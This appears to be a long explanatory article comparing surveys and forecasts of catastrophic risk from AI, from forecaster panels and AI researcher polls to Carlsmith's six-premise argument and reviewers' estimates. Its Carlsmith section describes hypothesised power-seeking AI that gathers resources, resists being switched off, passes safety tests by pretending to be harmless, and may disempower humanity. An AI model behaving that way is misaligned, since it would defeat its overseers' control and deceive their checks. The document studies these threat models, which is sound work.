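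The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. People who predicted the next three years well were about as worried about 2100 as people who predicted them badly. One reason, according to Morris, is that the worried and the unworried expected the same results on many short-run questions, so the outcomes couldn't show which group was right about extinction.

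The check therefore weakens one possible reason for the superforecasters' 0.38%, the expectation that AI would improve slowly, but it doesn't show that either their figure or the experts' 3% is right. A superforecaster who relied on that expectation should now raise the estimate, perhaps to about 1%. That is the probability superforecasters gave to extinction by 2100 in a survey after the tournament, when they assumed AGI by 2070. Faster progress alone would therefore leave most of their disagreement with the experts in place. The remaining disagreement depends on how dangerous such AI would be and how well people would control it, which test scores don't show.

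The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### The 2026 expert panel

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public. The panel repeats some questions to show how opinions change, and it records how unsure each person is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

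In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 marks a new epoch, such as the rise of humans. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Their mean forecast had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' had risen from 7.86 to 8.06.

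The scale measures how large AI's effect is, not whether it is good or bad. When asked about the next 20 years in the United States, 57.5% of the panel's experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI's overall effect would be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. AGI meant AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the question was about panellists' agreement, the answers also depend on guesses about colleagues' opinions. Such wording is easy to misreport, and the institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, because one first-round question had asked people to predict each other's answers.

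The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, returned to the tournament's definition of catastrophe and asked about two different worlds. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

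| AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute says the risk is roughly five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is about 12 times as high. The difference in percentage points, however, is smallest for 2030, at less than one point, and reaches eight points by 2100.

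Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought rapid progress was more dangerous because it would give governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective laws.

These figures are comparable with those from 2022 because the definition is the same. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, without assuming any particular speed of progress. The panel's experts gave 10% even when they assumed rapid progress, and 2% when they assumed slow progress, which is about what the superforecasters gave in 2022. The way the institute chose its experts is a more plausible explanation for the lower figures than a change of opinion. The tournament drew partly on organisations that work on existential risk, while the panel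 draws on a wider range of specialists. Opinions may have changed in four years, but AI experts seem unlikely to have become less worried while AI was advancing faster than they had forecast.

The panel also estimated how much of the total risk comes from AI. In the rapid world, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow world, AI's share was roughly 30%. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming involved in every other risk, making a catastrophe without AI hard to imagine. Others replied that the main non-AI risks remained substantial on their own.

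Some questions in the ninth wave covered milder outcomes that could still leave the world much worse off. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance that at least two of the other eight become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25%, compared with 5% for a catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress.

### How thresholds change the answer

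The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, the lowest threshold the panel considered. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Panellists most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Superforecasters were the most confident that such an event would happen, but also the most positive about AI overall. These views are compatible because a technology can cause a deadly accident and still do far more good than harm.

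The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues also used $100 billion as a threshold, but paired it with more than 1 million deaths, 20,000 times as many as the panel did. The panel's threshold is therefore much easier to reach through deaths than through cost, which is not the case in the Delphi study. If an AI error shut down a power grid, killing 60 people and costing $1 billion, the panel would count it as a major harm event. On the Delphi scale, it would be "substantial" by its deaths and "severe" by its cost, and well short of "catastrophic" by either. A cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would reach the top threshold in both studies.

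The next table compares estimates for roughly the same date. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that a major harm event happens at all, and a one-in-four chance that, if it does, it happens by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

| Study and group | What counts | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2031 | about 16% |
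| Delphi study, misalignment only, business as usual | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion | 2030 | about 17% |
| 2026 panel, experts, rapid progress | More than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 1% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | More than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% |
| 2026 panel, experts, slow progress | More than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2030 | 0.02% |

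The probability falls by a factor of about 800 from the first row to the last, with most of the drop between the $100 billion threshold and the death of a tenth of humanity. Because the first and last rows cover different outcomes, quoting them as two views of "AI risk" would suggest a disagreement that may not exist.

The similar probabilities in the first two rows are harder to explain, because the Delphi threshold is far higher in deaths and no lower in money, and the Delphi figure covers only one of 24 risks. The Delphi study reported means, while the panel's figures are medians. The experts also came from different places. The panel's question concerned a single event, while some Delphi experts added up losses over five years.

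Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the panel's median forecast is $25 billion for 2026, $35 billion for 2028 and $46 billion for 2031. On these forecasts, cumulative losses would pass $100 billion within about four years, though only part of the total would be due to AI.

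## AI researchers asked to divide 100% between good and bad outcomes

The 2022 tournament found some of its experts through organisations that already worried about existential risk. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers more broadly in October 2023. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before in any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), and 2,778 replied. They estimated how very advanced AI would turn out for humanity in the long run. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome (the survey's example was human extinction), and the mean was 9%.

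These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Opinion may well have changed since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% preferred faster progress. Support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely researchers think bad outcomes are, however, so the 2023 survey remains a useful baseline.

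### Five levels, from extremely good to extremely bad

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. This means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for the 2,704 people who answered:

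| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing much more than before | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians to only 75%.

Researchers gave an average probability of 27% to a bad outcome of some kind. This is the sum of the means for the two bad levels, which can be added because the levels are exclusive. Two thirds of it went to "on balance bad" and one third to an extremely bad outcome (the bottom row), although news reports concentrated on the latter.

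It is hard to say what such a world would look like, because the survey gave no examples for the three middle levels. One respondent could call a permanent dictatorship "on balance bad" and another "extremely bad". A disaster that killed a billion people has no obvious place on the scale either, since the question was about the long run and humanity might recover. A separate question gives some idea of what worried respondents. Of the 1,345 people who rated a list of possible problems, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. They may have found these problems especially likely, especially harmful, or both.

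About 64% of researchers gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Of the 68% who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so optimism is a poor guide to a researcher's p(doom). Of those who considered bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Across the whole sample, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

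*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version, October 2025) compares these answers with earlier rounds. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The mean fell even though researchers expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. In 2022 they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and in 2023 by 2047.

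The constant 5% median may partly reflect people's preference for round numbers rather than a settled opinion. If many respondents choose 5%, the median can stay there while the answers above and below it change. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used the same five levels and drew on two of the same conferences, found a median of only 2%.

### Three ways of asking about extinction

Near the end of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

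| Cause and horizon in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The estimates in the first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median and mean estimates were higher. Based on the published standard deviations, the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency, with means of 15.7% for the general wording and 20.5% for loss of control.

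Each researcher saw only one of the three questions, so this result doesn't mean that any of them contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read the second question as asking how likely disaster would be if humans could not control AI.

Adding a time limit should lower the probability, and it fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within the next 100 years, which would fit their forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. Or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

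There is a larger discrepancy between the three questions and the five-level one. The answers to the three questions together average about 16.6%, while almost the same group of people gave a mean of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes on the five-level question. The 9% should be the higher figure, because that category covers every extremely bad outcome and the question assumes that very advanced AI exists. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the two types of question as close, which is true of the medians but not of the means.

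One possible reason is that a person dividing 100% among five levels has to take probability away from the other four to give more to disaster, whereas a person asked about disaster alone does not. Another is that some respondents might not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. These answers are too imprecise to separate a 5% risk from a 10% one. They are better evidence that a large share of AI researchers consider the risk far from negligible, because between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on which of the four wordings they saw, gave it at least a 10% chance.

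The answers also don't give a probability of extinction, because every question allowed for other outcomes too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 nonetheless said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments. The 2022 tournament's AI experts, who were asked about extinction alone, gave a median of 3% by 2100. A median of 5% within a century for extinction or disempowerment is compatible with that, and could even imply a lower figure for extinction alone.

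### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The survey reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of recipients responded. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's concern. Grace and colleagues reply that 15% is normal for a survey of this size, since the expected rate is about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. They also offered respondents $50, and the invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk.

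A sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal, so the survey's other checks matter more. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. The best check is to look at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out the survey, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond than others but gave higher medians, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall figures.

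Some bias in the other direction probably remains. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why, and two of the twelve who gave a reason wanted to prevent effects they expected such research to have, such as drawing attention to distant risks instead of present ones. Experience in the field may also make a difference. Of respondents who had worked in their field for twenty years or more, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. AI Impacts reports that seniority had little effect on the answers, which is right when seniority is measured by citation counts.

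A University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers seems to contradict these results. Karanam cites it in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* to argue that they are not. AI Impacts objects that the survey had a response rate of only 4% and apparently threw out a fifth of the completed answers. The two findings may still be compatible. In AI Impacts' own survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Someone can hold that view and give a 5% chance of disaster without feeling "concerned" about an existential threat.

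### Are AI researchers experts on this question?

People who build AI systems know how the technology works, but they have no special training in predicting its effects on society. Only about 10% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their forecasts of AI progress also changed greatly with the wording of the question. Those asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave a 50% chance only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence that the forecasts, including the averages, are inaccurate.

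People who write "5%" may mean something far smaller. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds and gave examples of rare events, people's estimates of extinction risk were far lower than when it asked for a percentage. The public's median in percentages was also 5%, which weakens AI Impacts' argument that anyone who believed in a minuscule risk would round it to 0% or 1%. A better argument for taking the researchers' 5% literally is that those who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably come across other small risks, gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. People who lead work on AI safety give much higher ones.

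AI Impacts makes two modest claims for the survey. First, it refutes the once-common belief that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. The evidence for this is strong, and the forecasts only need to be honest, not accurate, to support it. Second, governments can't avoid guessing about a technology's risks, since any decision to speed it up or regulate it already assumes something about them. It is fair to say that a broad set of informed guesses is better than an unstated one, but that is a reason to study the question further, not to plan around the 5% figure.

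### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put a version of the general wording to the audience of a public lecture and got very different answers. The event, held at Harvard University in March 2026, was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the survey both before and after.

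The audience's mean estimate before the talk was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' 16.2%. The obvious reason is that they had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. But the question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers were conditional probabilities. Someone who expects governments to step in could consistently answer 50% to this question and 15% to the original. The audience also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number, and four of those ranges started at 40% or higher, which may have made high answers seem normal. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these differences and add that AI had advanced a great deal since 2023, but their study can't show how much each factor contributed.

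After the event the mean was 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the paper reports it as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoints. That makes the effect look larger than it was, because a median can only jump a whole range at a time. In fact 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The less familiar people were with the subject, the more likely they were to raise their estimate:

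| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups had started with similar estimates, so the event seems to have made them diverge. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models may understand human values more easily because they learn from human writing. But only two experts changed their answers, so the difference may be due to chance. It is less surprising that no expert raised their estimate, since they had presumably heard Soares's case before.

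The study had no comparison group, and people answered the second survey right after hearing a persuasive speaker who had co-written the study. Some may have felt pressure to agree, even anonymously, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Still, the less familiar listeners' answers shifted by 10 points or more after about an hour of discussion, twice the gap between the highest and lowest means for the three question wordings given to researchers.

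## What AI safety leaders say about extinction and disempowerment

AI safety leaders give much higher odds of disaster than AI researchers in general. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people working on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and nobody answered below 5%. The median was 5% when AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 about a similar outcome within 100 years.

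The safety leaders still disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the highest was 95%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but a second cluster was at 50% and above, and nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

The summit question didn't mention AI, so the answers are less comparable with AI researchers' estimates than they seem. The question covered every route to extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. One respondent thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about and wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Most attendees probably had AI in mind, but each person's figure is strictly an upper limit on what they would have said about AI alone.

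### One number for several levels of harm

The question also combined extinction and disempowerment, which many respondents wanted to treat separately. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another thought the two went together, because giving up control would probably end badly whatever methods people used to align AI with human aims. But this respondent thought humanity could avoid disempowerment.

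An answer of 25% could therefore mean 8% for extinction and 17% for disempowerment, or 22% and 3%.

Respondents also defined disempowerment differently. One didn't count futures in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species, possibly AI, that kept many human values. A third asked how much control most people have over their own time even now. Someone using a narrower definition would have given a lower probability than someone who expected the same futures but counted every permanent loss of control.

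So the 25% isn't a probability of extinction, or quite a probability of existential catastrophe. Some respondents included futures they might be happy with, and the question left out other permanent losses of humanity's potential, such as a stagnant civilisation that humans still control.

### Earlier AGI and higher risk

The organisers also asked when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined it as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not it was in use. The median answer was 2033, and 73% of respondents gave a date before the end of 2035.

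People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. It accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates and, with 59 people, is close to what chance could produce.

Timing may still matter in the wider debate. The latest date anyone gave for AGI was 2045, which leaves 55 years for a disaster before 2100. If the sample had included people who expect AGI in 2090 or never, the correlation would probably have been stronger. Within this group, most of the disagreement must come from something other than the arrival date, such as how hard AI will be to control or what counts as disempowerment.

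### Where respondents wanted more work

Respondents then rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeovers by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on them. Work on making the future better, beyond just ensuring survival, scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, so on average respondents slightly favoured putting fewer resources into it.

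The question was about changes to current spending, so the answers don't show that respondents thought a human takeover more likely than an AI takeover. Someone could give misaligned AI a 20% chance of taking over and human dictators 5%, and still want the next researcher to work on dictators because far more people already work on misaligned AI. One respondent said their ratings reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Another thought human takeover would be easier for politicians and the public to understand, which is a reason to work on it whatever its probability. A third expected national security agencies to deal with AI-assisted bioterrorism but saw them as a likely source of authoritarian rule, so private effort would be more useful against the latter.

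The ratings suggest that many attendees thought the safety community had underestimated this danger. In memos written for the event, there was broad agreement that concentrated power and entrenched authoritarian rule could matter as much as misalignment. But it isn't clear whether a permanent dictatorship would count in the survey's headline figure, since most people would lose control over their future but a few humans would keep it.

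Respondents' views on misaligned AI varied with when they expected AGI, which the average doesn't show. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on the problem, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. Jan, a commenter on the results, guessed that respondents had also understood the task differently, with some assuming a fixed budget, in which more for one problem meant less for another, and others voting for growth in every area.

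### Bensinger's survey in 2021

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had surveyed a similar community five years earlier. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They included researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. DeepMind researchers also received the questions, but no respondent gave DeepMind as their employer.

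Both questions were about the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was too little technical safety research, and in the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

The second figure was usually higher because good research might not be enough. Several respondents pointed out that a company could ignore a known solution or apply it badly, or that anyone who used it could lose out to competitors. One person answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, reasoning that technical research was necessary but that avoiding disaster would also take major efforts of many other kinds.

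The phrase "drastically less" caused at least as much trouble as "disempowerment" did in 2026. One respondent complained that it could describe either a wonderful future that might have been even better or the destruction of the world, and gave an answer between the two. Another gave 50% to the second question but said a narrow reading would lower it to about 15%. In the discussion afterwards, Bensinger said he would count losing 10% of the future's value as "drastically less", whereas Ord's definition of existential catastrophe requires the loss of most of humanity's potential. Bensinger later thought it would have been better to state a percentage in the question.

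The answers to the second question also differed greatly between organisations:

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 30% |
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named organisations except MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| No organisation given | 45% | 35% |

Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, so one more reply could have changed their average a lot. Without those five, the overall mean would have been about 35%. Some of the respondents who gave no organisation may also have worked there.

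Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to an outcome close to the one in his first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents (58%) who fitted that description did. He suggested that the field had changed since he first made the prediction in 2017, but he also took the result as evidence that the prediction had been too confident.

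### A similar survey with a much lower median

Nine months before Bensinger's survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed an overlapping group for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They wrote to 135 researchers, at more organisations than Bensinger did, and received 75 replies. The median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%, compared with 30% and 40% for Bensinger's second question. These estimates should have been higher than Bensinger's, because the definition also covered deliberate misuse of AI and cases where humanity used AI so badly that it permanently fell far short of its potential.

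Part of the gap comes from who replied. About 19% of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 2% of those in the survey by Clarke and colleagues. But this can't explain the whole gap, because Bensinger's mean would still have been about 35% without the MIRI respondents.

The answer format may have contributed to the difference between the two surveys' results. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. That list may have made low answers look normal. Bensinger's respondents also knew that the survey came from a colleague with a high estimate, and some had just followed an online argument in which he defended it.

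Some people discussing Bensinger's results suspected that researchers understated their fears in public to avoid sounding like cranks. One remembered feeling odd about giving 65% in the earlier survey to something they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. Such understatement could explain why surveys produce higher figures than signed public statements. It doesn't explain the gap between these two surveys, because neither published respondents' names.

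### Who gets invited

The summit's guest list also limited who took the 2026 survey. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, runs the summit. According to CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, a committee of eight advisers picked some of that year's 160 or so guests based on their work and how helpful they might be to other attendees, and about 25 people recommended others who were less well known. CEA said it was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. If the 2026 guests were chosen in a similar way, the label "AI safety leaders" overstates how prominent the sample was, and people outside these networks had little chance of being invited.

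Jan objected that the guests were heavily selected for the views common around effective altruism and two of its hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. Jan guessed that they represented roughly 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Jan also described an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people who broadly agree, give them memos by prominent members of the group, poll them, and then report that leaders in the field agree. Several of the recommended memos had argued for more work on takeovers by humans using AI, the problem that later received the highest rating.

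Ollie Rodriguez, who ran the survey, accepted the first point as fair for an event about existential risk but thought Jan exaggerated the memos' influence. The organisers recommended some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and memos about the dangers of aligned AI did well. Rodriguez also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though he didn't have complete data. The published comments support his view that attendees disagreed about a lot. That is a good answer to the charge that the summit manufactured a consensus, but it doesn't show that a broader group would give the same average.

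The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that Rodriguez had missed the point, because other groups care about existential risk too. He listed five:

- MIRI and those who share its outlook
- Pause AI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful systems
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems and human institutions will interact, among whom he counted himself and Jan
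- people around Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing ahead

An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented. Ngo was more concerned that the survey averaged the answers of a few influential thinkers with those of many people who were not leaders. He proposed checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the prevailing view from each group, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score on that test.

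Inviting more people from the missing groups could raise or lower the 25% median. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum writer aog describes MIRI, Pause AI and their allies as united by a high p(doom), so including more of them would probably raise it. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed alignment work as "very fringe", so including more academics would probably lower it. Adding both groups could leave the median almost unchanged but make the spread much wider.

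Even a balanced guest list would not remove selection bias. People rarely make a career of preventing a disaster they think has a negligible chance of happening, and those who expect AGI in the distant future have less reason to work on its dangers now. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* criticised citing surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind staff who work on long-term AI without mentioning this bias, and compared this to citing a poll of specialists in one branch of philosophy.

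But safety specialists also know the arguments better than most people, so their higher estimates could partly reflect that knowledge. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or it may be that only worried people learn them. The Harvard study by Kestin and Soares gives limited support to the first explanation, because the listeners who knew least beforehand raised their estimates most.

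## Estimates made by multiplying premises

The safety leaders' median of 25% doesn't show which beliefs produced it. To make such beliefs explicit, some researchers split the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given all the earlier ones, and multiply the results. People whose final estimates differ widely can then see which steps they disagree about. Critics object that the method biases the final estimate downward.

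### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the method to the danger from AI systems that make plans, understand how the world works and have objectives their developers did not intend. Power helps with almost any objective, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Even without any hostility to people, such systems might therefore try to gain money, computing resources or influence, and try to stop people from switching them off.

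His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
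| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Such systems permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

"Highly capable" here means better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

Carlsmith gave his lowest probabilities, 40%, to the difficulty of building safe systems and to disempowerment. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power in any circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets. Developers can restrict those circumstances, test for bad behaviour and train against it. A system might pass the tests by pretending to be harmless, though Carlsmith thought this would take a fairly specific pattern of incentives. On disempowerment,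 a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of control of the world, and governments and companies might still respond well to failures of that size.

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought another point or two might be justified, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't want readers to take the exact figures too seriously. When he used low or high values for every premise, the results ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

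None of these figures is a probability of extinction, and whether a takeover would kill everyone is a separate question.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and give their own numbers. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment added 21 superforecasters, and the table shows their medians in one row.

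| Estimates in % | Feasible by 2070 | Incentives | Safe AI much harder | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
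| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Two reviewers are missing from the table. Soares combined several of the steps, and an anonymous computer scientist, whose overall estimate was below 0.001%, may have misread the last premise.

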